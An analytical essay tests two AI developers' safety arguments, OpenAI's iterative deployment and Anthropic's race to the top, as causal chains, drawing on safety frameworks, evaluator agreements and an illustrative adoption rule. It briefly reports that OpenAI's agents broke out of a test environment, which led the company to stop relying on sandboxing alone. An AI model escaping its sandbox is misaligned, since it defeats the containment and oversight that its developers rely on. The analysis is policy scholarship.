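# Iterative deployment and the race to the top: testing two causal claims made by AI developers

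## The two claims and how to test them

Iterative deployment and the race to the top are two arguments that AI companies give for building models they call dangerous. OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment is that a developer that releases gradually more capable models learns from their use and gives society time to adjust. Anthropic's argument, the race to the top, is that a company that cares about safety and stays among the leaders causes its competitors to improve their practices. Both are claims about cause and effect, so a company can sincerely believe either one and be wrong. OpenAI has been releasing language models since GPT-2 in 2019, and Anthropic has been its rival since 2021, so both claims now have a record.

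### The two companies

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a non-profit with a mission to develop AI responsibly. According to the broadcaster DW, this was enough to draw top engineers away from Google. The company wants artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans, to benefit all of humanity. Its launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 set off the current commercial race. OpenAI is now a public benefit corporation, which The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026) describes as a legal designation for companies that pledge to balance shareholders' interests with the public good.

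Anthropic came out of a disagreement between its seven founders and OpenAI's leaders over how to develop and manage AI. Dario Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016 and became its vice president of research, a role in which he helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3, as the Council on Foreign Relations noted when it hosted him. His sister Daniela joined in 2018 and rose to vice president of safety and policy. In December 2020 the two left with Jared Kaplan, Chris Olah, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Jack Clark. The seven formally founded Anthropic the next month, according to Financial Express' *How seven OpenAI defectors built Anthropic into a trillion-dollar AI contender* (2026). Amodei, giving one side's account of the break, said there is no use arguing "when you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them" (Business Today, 2026).

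Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. It listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of about $2 trillion. *Anthropic's IPO* (bdnews24, 2026) put its revenue for the first half of the year at $16.29 billion, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. Its seven founders keep 50.1 per cent of the votes, and an independent trust can elect a majority of the board. Both companies are frontier developers, meaning they train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of the day.

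OpenAI and Anthropic both justify building a potentially dangerous technology on the premise that it is coming whether or not they take part. OpenAI argues that the benefits are too great for society to stop forever, and that stopping forever is probably impossible anyway, so developers and society have to work out how to build it well. Anthropic argues that some of the many actors able to build powerful AI will do so, so the size of the risk depends on how they do it, and a careful company can change that. Amodei adds that authoritarian states must not get there first. A reader who rejects the shared premise will find neither claim persuasive, even if the later steps hold up.

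The answers also suit the companies' commercial interests. Anthropic disclosed in its stock market prospectus that more than 80 per cent of its latest quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Its income therefore depends on staying at the frontier, which its theory of safety also recommends. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*, describes a company fighting to reconcile its founding mission with commercial pressure. The companies' claims may still be true, but their commercial interest in them is a good reason not to rely on either company's own assessment.

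### The claims as causal chains

Stated as a sequence of causes, iterative deployment goes like this:

1. A developer releases a series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last, instead of one very capable model after a long silence.
2. People use them. The developer sees failures and misuse that its own tests missed, and users, firms and officials find out for themselves what the models can do.
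3. The developer repairs its safeguards, while others build defences, settle on norms and pass laws.
4. All this is in place before anyone has a model whose failure or misuse could be catastrophic.

The word "before" matters most because the claim is about timing. In its 2023 statement of plans for AGI, OpenAI argued that people should work out what they want from AI "while the stakes are relatively low". The quantity to measure is the adaptation lag, the time between the public's first exposure to a capability and a working defence, norm or law. If a capability becomes dangerous eighteen months after the public first meets a weak version of it, a defence that takes twelve months vindicates gradual release, but a law that takes thirty months does not, even if it is an excellent law.

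Staged and restricted releases are easy to confuse with iterative deployment. In a staged release, a developer releases a single model in steps, by size or by group of users, over weeks or months. In a restricted release, only chosen users, such as security defenders, get a model or some of its abilities. Both may serve iterative deployment, but they also keep most people from using the model for a while, which reduces the exposure the chain depends on. Internal deployment, where a developer's own staff and systems use a model that outsiders have not seen, may teach the developer a good deal but teaches the public nothing.

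The race to the top has a different sequence:

1. One company adopts a safety practice that outsiders can see, or that costs it something.
2. Job candidates, customers, journalists and regulators start to expect the same of its rivals.
3. The rivals adopt the practice.
4. The risk from the whole industry falls below what it would have been without the first company.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds a route that needs no outside pressure, since companies can use safety techniques that others publish. He does not deny that competition can also lead companies to cut safety measures (the race to the bottom), but he claims that example and market pressure are strong enough to counteract this.

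Amodei also concedes that a company in the lead, while it has more influence on the others, speeds up the whole field. The net effect of the race to the top is therefore the danger removed when rivals copy good practices, minus the danger added when everyone moves faster. OpenAI's 2023 statement likewise names "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible harms of deployment. Neither company has put a number on either effect, so someone could accept every step of Amodei's mechanism and still think the race to the top does more harm than good.

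### What the companies put in writing

Much of the evidence on both claims comes from documents the companies write about themselves. One such document is the safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous model capabilities to the safeguards they require. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which it first published in September 2023 and rewrote as version 3.0 in February 2026.

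The original worked by if-then commitments. If a model reached a capability threshold, such as enough biological skill to help someone make a weapon, then the framework called for stricter protections against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) says it switched on one such set of protections, ASL-3 (the third of its "AI Safety Levels"), in May 2025. ASL-3 includes classifiers, which are programs that screen what users type and what the model answers, and block dangerous material.

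Thresholds turned out to be hard to apply. By 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests the company could run, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to establish that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end. The company applied the safeguards as a precaution. Two companies can therefore publish nearly the same threshold and act on it at quite different times.

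A system card is a developer's own report on a model's safety tests and risks, usually published at release. A framework is a promise made in advance, and neither document measures how much danger the public is in.

### Where the chains can break

Any link in either chain can fail even when the earlier ones hold. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to taking on embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access to its models, data and staff. Anthropic promised them access like an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match it. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judged that the terms fell short of the pledge. OpenAI gives the assessors some of the resources its researchers use, depending on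 what each evaluation needs. Apollo may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish the finding independently. Mowshowitz still welcomed the agreements, and they are an improvement on having no assessors. This looks like the race to the top at work, although OpenAI adopted a weaker version of its rival's practice. Whether it makes anyone safer depends on what the assessors find and whether OpenAI acts on it.

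Iterative deployment can fail in the same way. A developer may learn a great deal about a model's everyday mistakes from millions of users, and nothing about the rare user who is secretly planning an attack. Officials may see what is happening and still not legislate. In its 2026 review, Anthropic found that government action on AI safety had moved slowly after three years of rapid progress in public view, which is useful evidence because the company wanted the opposite result. A defence that works against this year's model may also fail against next year's.

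If each of four links had an 80 per cent chance of holding, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold about 41 per cent of the time. This figure is only an illustration, because real links are not independent and most of them hold partially. Still, people can easily find each step of an argument plausible and then place more confidence in the conclusion than the steps justify. The usual error in this dispute is to treat evidence for a middle link as proof of the last one. For example, a rival's publication of a similar safety framework is evidence of imitation, but it doesn't show whether the rival follows the framework, whether the framework covers the right dangers, or whether the risk fell.

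### Counterfactuals, common causes and selected evidence

A counterfactual is what would have happened had the company acted differently. The race to the top depends on one, since Amodei claims that overall risk is lower than it would be if Anthropic did not exist. Nobody can observe a world without Anthropic, so people argue from episodes, including one from the company's early history. Singh (2026) writes in *Anthropic* that the founders kept their chatbot Claude from the public because they feared starting a race, and that OpenAI then started one with ChatGPT. This supports the view that one company's restraint changes little, which suits companies that want to release. But it is a single case, and it can't show how the race would have gone if OpenAI had also waited.

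The difficulty in testing iterative deployment is choosing what to compare it with, and much of the apparent disagreement about it is disagreement about this choice. OpenAI compares a gradual transition with a sudden one, which makes gradual release look sensible. A critic can accept this and still object that the real alternative was an equally gradual series of models released at half the speed, or one released first to a few trusted users.

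A common cause is a third factor that makes several companies act alike without copying one another. If two companies adopt the same safeguard against biological misuse in the same summer, the second may have followed the first, or each may have adopted it independently because both companies' models had reached the same level of biological skill that spring. The order of events would be the same either way, so the dates alone are not enough to tell which happened.

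The real cases follow this pattern. Anthropic counts it as a success of the RSP that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* suggests that some of the resemblance may be parallel development by large laboratories under similar regulatory pressure. He offers this as a caution on his blog and does not show that it happened, but Anthropic's evidence is mainly the order of events, which we would also expect from parallel development. The case of the embedded evaluators is more complicated. OpenAI presented its November agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, a voluntary safety agreement that leading AI companies signed in September 2026, and did not mention Altman's pledge to match Anthropic. If that account is accurate, OpenAI was responding to a common cause. But the accord came after Anthropic's commitment and called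 for similar steps, so Anthropic may have helped bring about the common cause as well.

Selected evidence is another problem. A company that believes in its own strategy will notice the practices that spread and may not keep a list of those that no one took up. Anthropic's 2026 review is franker than most corporate writing, since it reports that the thresholds did not produce the consensus about risk that the company had hoped for. Even so, Anthropic chose what to count, and a success rate must include the practices that others ignored. With iterative deployment, selection can instead make the strategy look worse than it is, because misuse that early feedback helped to prevent leaves no incident to record, while critics can point to the harms from released models.

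### The five questions

The dispute turns on five questions of fact:

1. Do developers learn things from public use that they could not have learned by testing before release? If they do not, the developer's half of the case for iterative deployment goes, and only society's adjustment is left.
2. Do working defences, norms and laws arrive before a capability can do serious harm?
3. Does each release push rivals to build and release faster than they otherwise would? This one bears on both claims, because both companies concede that the effect may exist.
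4. When rivals take up a safety practice, do they do it because another company went first, and do they take up the substance or only the name?
5. Do companies keep to their safety practices when these cost them money, time or a lead? Anthropic warned investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less constrained competitors. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, and by Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), it gave the competitive cost of that pause as a reason for common standards, which would let a developer be careful without losing ground.

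## The case for gradual release

OpenAI's argument begins with people's poor record of predicting AI. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, its February 2023 statement of plans, OpenAI wrote that most expert predictions in the field had been wrong so far, and that the right answers on questions such as bias or lost jobs would depend on the path the technology took. If nobody can work out in advance how to make powerful AI safe, people have to learn by using it, and it is better to learn with weak systems than with strong ones. OpenAI therefore planned to deploy its systems as they grew more powerful, to reduce the number of situations in which the world has "one shot to get it right".

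The argument includes at least five ways release could make the world safer. They depend on different facts, so a reader could reject some and still accept the rest.

### Five ways release could help

The most direct benefit is that the developer learns. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from March 2025, describes safety as a science that has to test systems in the real world as well as the laboratory. This works only if public use reveals problems that testing missed and the developer fixes them. The lessons also have to carry over to the next model, though OpenAI calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

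The developer also has to keep control of what it releases. This is one reason OpenAI offered GPT-3 in 2020 through an API, which lets other firms' software send requests to a model on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI (2024) explained in a comment to the US agency NTIA that it could not easily predict what people would build, and that an API let it respond to misuse and widen access over time. A developer cannot take back a model's weights once it has published them, so most of what it learns afterwards can help only with the next model.

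The second benefit is that people and institutions adapt through experience. An official who has used a chatbot probably has a better idea of what to regulate than one who has only read about it. But people adapt to the ways they use AI, which may be very different from what it can do. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) called the gap between how most people used AI and what it could do "immense", and said most of the world still thought of AI as chatbots and better search. Someone who asks a model for recipes learns very little about what the same model could do to a bank's software. I therefore expect adaptation to work best for things ordinary people run into, such as fake images and machine-written homework, and worst for AI's expert skills in biology or hacking.

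Gradual release also lets mistakes happen early. OpenAI would rather people make them while a failure means an embarrassing answer than when it means an attack on a hospital. This works only for harms that people can notice and recover from. The developer also has to recognise, before releasing a model, whether it could cause harms that people can't notice or recover from, and it can't infer this from a good record with harmless models.

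A fourth benefit is that the public can take part in decisions. In 2023 OpenAI hoped that society would agree on very wide bounds for the use of AI and leave individuals free within them. It went further in a June 2026 policy blueprint quoted by MLex (2026), writing that no single lab should decide the pace of AI innovation and that the choice belongs to democratic processes. Its newsletter post *Keeping America out in front on AI* calls democratic decision-making central to society's resilience. People can probably argue better about a technology they have used. But a company decides to release a model before the public discusses it, so people would be voting on a capability that millions already rely on, which is different from voting on whether to have it.

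Finally, gradual release keeps each step small. If the last model did little harm and the new one is only slightly more capable, the developer is unlikely to be catastrophically wrong about it. This argument assumes that danger grows roughly in line with capability and that releases keep up with what the developer has built. If a company trains five models, each slightly more capable than the last, and releases only the fifth, the public gets one large step.

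### Why progress has to be continuous

All five benefits depend to some degree on AI improving continuously, as OpenAI has said explicitly. The company used to think of AGI as a moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. By March 2025, it saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

If progress is discontinuous, developers can learn little from today's system about the later one that matters. They can only practice, by treating weak systems more cautiously than their abilities seem to warrant. OpenAI says it did this with GPT-2 in 2019, when it initially withheld the model over fears of malicious use.

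If progress is continuous, the next system will resemble the current one, and the best information about how the next one might fail comes from watching people use the current one. Holding the current system back is then bad for safety, because the developer starts work on a stronger system knowing less than it could have. This is why OpenAI says that in a continuous world deployment "aids rather than opposes safety". It adds that people saw the launch of ChatGPT as either a setback for safety or a chance to learn, depending on the kind of progress they expected.

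Continuity makes deployment informative, but that doesn't mean the information outweighs the harm a release does or the competition it provokes. A developer could also get some of that information from a few thousand chosen testers.

If the premise is false, most of the argument fails. Lessons from weak models would not transfer, people would adapt to the wrong thing, and a long run of harmless releases would give people false confidence. Some benefits would remain, such as legislators who take AI seriously and companies practiced in handling incidents. But withholding models would look much more reasonable, because releasing them would reveal less about the dangers that matter.

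Danger can also jump when capability rises smoothly. Suppose, as an illustration, that a cyberattack takes ten independent steps and a model must get all of them right. If it succeeds at each step 70 per cent of the time, the whole attack works about 3 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent per step, it works about 35 per cent of the time. This steady improvement in reliability would make the model a serious weapon, but people who had used the earlier version would have seen its attacks nearly always fail.

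Progress can also be continuous but too fast for defences to keep up. If the gap between a weak version of a capability and a dangerous one shrinks from eighteen months to six, a defence that takes twelve months to build arrives too late, even though the steps in capability are no bigger than before.

OpenAI acknowledged this problem as early as 2023, when it wrote that even if the transition started slowly, it expected the final stages to go quite quickly, because AI might speed up its own development. It thought a slower takeoff (the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it) would be easier to make safe. In September 2026, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, the company warned that AI which improves itself without enough safeguards could advance faster than humans can understand or supervise. It said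 that fully autonomous self-improvement was not happening yet. *Resilience in the age of AI*, from the company's charitable arm, the OpenAI Foundation, makes a similar point about society as a whole. It names speed as the critical difference between AI and earlier technologies, and notes that learning to live safely with fire took millennia.

OpenAI described two schools of thought on this in a November 2025 post. On one view, AI is a "normal technology" and will spread as the printing press and the internet did, giving people time to adapt with the usual tools of public policy. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a similar view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), where they count even transformative inventions such as electricity as normal. On the other view, superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) will arrive and spread at a speed humanity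 has never seen. OpenAI concluded that ordinary regulation might not do much in that case, and that developers would probably need to work closely with several governments.

This suggests that gradual release matters most between the two extremes, when progress is fast enough for early warning to matter but slow enough for people to act on it. If AI is a normal technology, society will mostly adapt whether or not developers have a deliberate strategy for it. If superintelligence arrives quickly, earlier chatbots will have done very little to prepare people for it.

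### Where OpenAI says release should stop

OpenAI has never argued for releasing everything. In 2023 it said it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and harms shifted. Its March 2025 text gave possible alternatives to a general release. OpenAI could test a model in secure settings, deploy it in a constrained environment or limit it to trusted users. It could also keep the model to itself and publish only the tools or technologies the model had helped to develop. For example, patients could receive a medicine designed by a dangerous model without anyone outside OpenAI having access to the model.

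OpenAI sets firmer limits in its *Preparedness Framework*, under which it does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it must also have safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while Critical capability could open up unprecedented ones.

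One of OpenAI's criteria for tracking a capability is also that the harm be "instantaneous or irremediable". Learning from mistakes cannot work for such harms, because there is either no time to respond or no way to repair the damage. The framework therefore sets a limit on iterative deployment. OpenAI proposes to learn by releasing up to that limit, beyond which it has to establish safety by some other means first.

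OpenAI itself decides where the edge lies. An internal group of its leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process. These people have to decide before release, using pre-release testing, but the case for iterative deployment rests on the assumption that this kind of testing will miss things.

OpenAI also treats alignment, the work of making a model act on its developers' and users' intentions, as a separate need. In November 2025 it wrote that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them robustly. Alignment is a separate need because society can learn to spot fraudulent emails but has no obvious way to adapt to a system that works against human control and outmatches the people trying to stop it. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) says he does not mean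 societal resilience to be the company's only safety strategy.

### How the argument changed

The 2023 version of the argument was mainly about giving people time. By November 2025 OpenAI was asking for a more active effort, which it called a resilience ecosystem. Its model was internet security, where a whole field of software, encryption, standards and emergency response teams developed to protect users, rather than any single policy or company. That field reduced the risk to a level people could live with but never eliminated it.

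In April 2026 Altman called this kind of work an expansion of iterative deployment. His examples were countermeasures that work against any pathogen, in case models make it easier to create new ones, and using AI quickly to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure. This changes the causal claim considerably. The 2023 claim was that release would cause adaptation, but Altman's version also needs somebody to fund and build the defences. That seems more realistic, but it makes it harder to credit release itself for any defence that arrives.

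OpenAI's account of the GPT-2 release also changed. In 2024 it described the staged release as an experiment that gave people time to assess the model, and said it published the full weights after seeing no significant misuse. In 2025 it attributed its initial caution to the old view of AI progress as discontinuous. Altman went further in April 2026, calling the concern over GPT-2 a "misplaced worry" that nevertheless led the company to discover iterative deployment.

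Altman is probably right that GPT-2 was harmless enough to publish, but the fear may still have been reasonable at the time, and OpenAI gained its confidence partly by watching what happened at each stage. By Altman's own account, the worry also led to one of the most important things the company has figured out. If so, OpenAI learned something from its early caution even though the danger never came. The episode is still weak evidence about later models, because releasing a harmless model does little to test a method for catching dangerous ones.

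The largest shift came in the autumn of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment during an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI concluded that it could not rely on sandboxing (sealing a model off from outside systems) alone. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The eventual goal is a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

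OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) described three stages: research in sandboxes, internal deployment among employees, and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. OpenAI accepted that the new requirements would slow releases, arguing that the ability to understand, align and secure models must stay ahead of their capabilities. In 2023, OpenAI learned mainly through public release, which now comes at the end of a long process of learning.

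This fits the original goal of not having only one chance to get things right, but many of the early chances now come inside the company. According to the Chinese news site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, employees at the internal stage can give a model access to the wider internet, the company's code and its infrastructure. A model could therefore do damage before anyone outside the company has used it.

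Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took the argument further on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed evolving limits on how intelligent superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. One suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The test for passing the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reported that Altman conceded on X that this was "not a natural position for me to be excited about".

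In 2023 OpenAI's default was to deploy and change course if evidence of danger emerged. The November 2026 proposal shifts the burden of proof and would have the developer stop at each threshold unless there is evidence of safety. The change is not a complete reversal, because the 2023 statement already called for independent audits before release, public standards on when to halt a training run and coordination to slow down at critical moments.

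OpenAI's position on regulation shows a similar mixture. In November 2025 it wanted minimal new burdens on almost all uses of then-current AI, and no patchwork of fifty state regimes. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, called for mandatory national safety rules that depend on a model's capabilities and promised to keep supporting state laws until Congress acted. The two positions are compatible if the rules apply only to the most capable models, but the second would require much more government action than the first.

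### Adaptation when nobody can contain the technology

Researchers outside the companies have made a different argument for societal adaptation, one that does not depend on trusting OpenAI. Its main statement is *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a 2024 paper by Bernardi and colleagues, which a post of the same name on the One Percent Rule blog summarises. A few large developers can restrict their own models, but as computing gets cheaper, small teams eventually become able to remove safety filters or train comparable systems. According to the post, training a top model cost millions in 2020 and a tenth as much two years later. If that rate held, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $1 million four years later, and restricting it at the source would only have delayed the danger.

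Society therefore also has to reduce the harm that a capability does once it has spread. Bernardi and colleagues divide the possible responses into avoidance (preventing the harmful use), defence (stopping it from doing damage) and remedy (recovering afterwards). If an attacker uses AI to disable a power grid, engineers need to know how to restart the grid from a complete shutdown. If a faked video deceives much of the electorate, officials need to be able to run the election again. These responses don't depend on the attacker's model having good safeguards, which is their main advantage over relying on developers.

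The argument is a good reason to prepare, but it only partly supports OpenAI's strategy. A city can practise restarting its electricity supply without anyone publicly releasing a model that might be used to attack it. Software companies need access to a strong hacking model to find their own weaknesses, but their customers don't. If powerful AI becomes widely available a few years after leading developers build it, a restricted release could give defenders those years as a head start, while an immediate public release would give attackers the same tools at the same time.

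Unlike restricted release, wide release creates pressure from people who have felt the problem themselves. The newsletter post *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* defines AI resilience as the capacity to adapt to the spread of advanced AI, and uses cars as its example. Complaints about car safety peaked in 1965. From around 1970, seatbelts, airbags, enforced speed limits and new attitudes to drink-driving began to reduce road deaths, even as the number of vehicles kept growing. A small group of expert testers would probably not have produced the same demand for change.

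The example also shows the harm in learning this way, since the improvements came after a great many people had died. Societies could keep learning from cars because each crash killed a few people and everyone else could demand safer ones. A failure that killed millions at once would not leave the same opportunity to learn.

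## The case for leading by example

OpenAI expects society to adjust to AI by using it. Anthropic's argument is about whether one company can change how other developers build their models. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei calls progress in AI inexorable but thinks people can still influence the order in which companies build things and how they release them: "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." Anthropic's explanation of how one company can influence an industry has developed over time.

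### The first argument was about research

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives studying large models as the main reason for building them. The company argued that large models differ in kind from small ones and that the differences can appear suddenly. Some of the worst problems might exist only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods also work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a developer trains a model to follow a written set of principles. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, people will need convincing evidence of it, which Anthropic thought could come only from large models. Renting access to another company's model would not be enough, because researchers need to look inside a model and retrain it.

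None of this requires Anthropic to influence anyone. The essay does not use the phrase "race to the top", and the closest it comes is a hope to "find and propagate safe ways to train powerful AI systems". In his published notes on the essay, Andy Matuschak objected that Anthropic had not explained how its actions would affect other labs, or why they would pay attention to its safety work. This was a fair complaint, although Anthropic did say it planned to make "externally legible commitments" to go beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards. Six months later it published the RSP.

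The essay also describes three scenarios for how hard AI safety might be, which help show when leading by example would matter. If safety is easy, catastrophe is unlikely whatever Anthropic does. If it is hard but solvable, spreading good methods could decide the outcome. If it is close to impossible, careful practice will not be enough, and Anthropic says its role would be to prove this and raise the alarm.

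Leading by example could therefore help most in the middle scenario. It could do harm in the worst one, because companies that copied Anthropic's safeguards might feel safe enough to carry on. Anthropic also warns that the worst scenario might look like the best one until very powerful systems exist, so nobody can simply check which one we are in before choosing a strategy.

### Four purposes of the RSP

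In its February 2026 post on version 3.0 of the RSP, Anthropic listed four ways in which it had hoped the original policy would work:

1. Inside the company, the policy would make safeguards a requirement for launching and training models, so that a growing staff would treat them as urgent.
2. Other companies would introduce similar policies, which might become voluntary industry standards or shape later laws. Anthropic calls this one the race to the top.
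3. The capability thresholds would create agreement about risk. When a model reached one, Anthropic would apply the safeguards itself and use its evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act.
4. Some later safeguards, such as reliable protection against misuse by states, would probably be beyond any single company. Anthropic hoped that by then the world would see the danger and governments would help to coordinate a response.

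Of the four, only the second depends on rivals copying Anthropic. The first needs nobody else's cooperation, and the last two rely heavily on governments. The argument is therefore stronger than the phrase "race to the top" suggests, because one company's example can also lead to law. Companies will tell a legislator who wants to require a safeguard that it is impractical, but that objection is much weaker if one successful company already uses it. Anthropic's later assessment of the four was mixed, but it concluded that its ASL-3 protections had been feasible at reasonable cost.

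Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) calls the approach "exportable", meaning that Anthropic wanted it to serve as a working prototype for other companies and a source of ideas for regulators. It also credits METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, with introducing the idea of such policies. Anthropic's contribution was therefore to be the first company to adopt an outsider's proposal. That is still valuable, because a policy no company has tried is easy to ignore. But METR could have taken the same proposal to another developer, so Anthropic can't claim all the credit for what followed.

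### Amodei's three channels

The second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier* gives the fullest statement of the race to the top. Amodei describes three ways one company's conduct could reduce the risk from all AI companies.

Published safety techniques are the simplest case of leading by example. Anthropic invested early in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside an AI model, and published its results. Some techniques also improve the product, which gives rivals a selfish reason to adopt them. Anthropic suggested in 2023 that developers might be encouraged to invest in safety research if it were shown that it could make models more valuable.

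However, a technique that makes models more useful can also speed up the field. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce answers they prefer. Anthropic acknowledged that people in AI safety often debate whether developing RLHF "really" counted as safety research, given how much economic value it created, though Anthropic believes it did. Still, the techniques that spread most easily may be the ones that accelerate AI the most.

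The second channel is competition for people and customers. Responsible practices attract talented staff, which encourages other companies to match them. Amodei says this works through "market-like forces" and doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. The first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes the aim as getting AI companies to compete on safety, by showing that a company can build carefully and still succeed commercially.

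The third channel, public analysis of risk, is less direct. If a company explains in detail what could go wrong with its models, journalists, researchers and legislators can supervise the whole industry better. Under version 3.0 of the RSP, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that covers any gaps between its own protections and those it recommends for the industry. An official who has read one can ask other developers about the same risks and gaps.

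However, a company that describes its weaknesses may look worse than one that keeps quiet, so this channel needs readers who can tell whether a company is more dangerous or only more open. Mowshowitz thinks the risk reports from leading developers have often been enlightening, and sometimes embarrassing for the companies. But he does not know how anyone could write reporting requirements that a reluctant developer would find difficult to game. A law could require other developers to use Anthropic's format without making their reports as honest.

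### The recruiting example

Amodei's main evidence for the second channel is his own experience. By his account, Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of one of its responsible practices. He asks people who accept a job to tell the companies they turned down that the practice was the reason. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice, "almost without fail". He says he has sometimes seen a similar effect with customers and the media.

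Amodei told an earlier version in a Lex Fridman Podcast interview, published as *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. His example was interpretability, which by then had gone three or four years without commercial use. He said that new recruits told other companies this work had drawn them to Anthropic, and that interpretability teams soon appeared elsewhere. Amodei thought that some rivals were inspired by the work, while others worried about looking less responsible.

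The mechanism is plausible because AI companies compete hard for a limited number of researchers and notice when they lose one, and a candidate who has already turned a company down is more convincing than one who only claims to care about safety. But the evidence is a chief executive's account of his own strategy. He does not name the companies, and a company can become "much more interested" in a practice without adopting it. He also chose the message that the recruits passed on. The interpretability teams might have appeared because Anthropic's published research was interesting, in which case the first channel would explain them.

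Mowshowitz thinks this dynamic usually has good effects, but he raises another problem. Candidates who want to seem a good fit for Anthropic may say they care about a practice, then repeat this to the companies they reject. Those companies would then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. If he is right, some of the pressure on rivals comes from a mistake they could eventually notice.

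Amodei acknowledges that other companies also influence Anthropic. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said, "Sometimes they do something great and we follow them." He also called the years since he left OpenAI "almost a side-by-side experiment" in two ways of building AI. But if the race to the top works, the experiment isn't clean, because Anthropic would have been changing OpenAI's behaviour all along. Comparing the two companies would then understate Anthropic's effect by leaving out the improvements it caused at OpenAI.

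### When a rival would copy a practice

Amodei compares these effects to Adam Smith's invisible hand, the economist's image of how separate choices in a market add up to a result that nobody planned. He thinks people underestimate them for that reason. He gives no formula, but if the forces are like those in a market, a simple rule should describe what a profit-seeking rival does. It adopts a practice when

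T + K + R + G > C + D

where T is the gain in talent, K the gain in customers, R the gain in reputation with the press and public, and G the goodwill of regulators. C is the direct cost, and D is what the company loses through delay. All four gains also depend on whether outsiders can see the practice and believe in it.

Anthropic's example works by changing these quantities. Publishing a technique lowers C, because rivals don't have to invent it themselves. Recruits who explain their choices raise T, or at least make rivals aware of it. Public analysis of risk can raise R and G by teaching people what to ask for.

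The table uses invented numbers to show what the rule implies for a rival considering three practices. Outsiders can barely observe the middle one, which is close monitoring of how the rival's staff use its most powerful models.

| Invented figures, in millions of dollars | Publish a safety policy | Monitor staff use of models | Pause training for three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total gain if outsiders could see everything | 40 | 60 | 500 |
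| Share that outsiders can see | all | a quarter | all |
| Gain the rival receives | 40 | 15 | 500 |
| Direct cost | 5 | 40 | 200 |
| Cost of delay | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Net result | +35 | −25 | −1,700 |

The rival publishes the policy but neither pauses nor adopts monitoring. The pause earns far more goodwill than the policy, but that goodwill is worth less than a quarter of what the pause costs. Monitoring would be worth $20 million to the company if everyone could see it, and it loses money only because they can't.

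The rule therefore predicts that only practices that are both cheap and visible will spread. It also predicts that rivals will copy the form of a practice more readily than its substance. Suppose that following the published policy strictly would cost another $300 million. If outsiders can't tell whether the company follows the policy, it can collect the $40 million and follow the policy loosely.

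The incentives also change over time. Once every company has an interpretability team, having one no longer helps any of them stand out to candidates or customers. Amodei accepted on the Lex Fridman Podcast that when others copy Anthropic, it loses its advantage and has to come up with something new. Rivals may still keep the practice to avoid being the only company without it. But if candidates and customers stop caring, the gains disappear while the costs remain, and the rule predicts that companies will quietly drop it.

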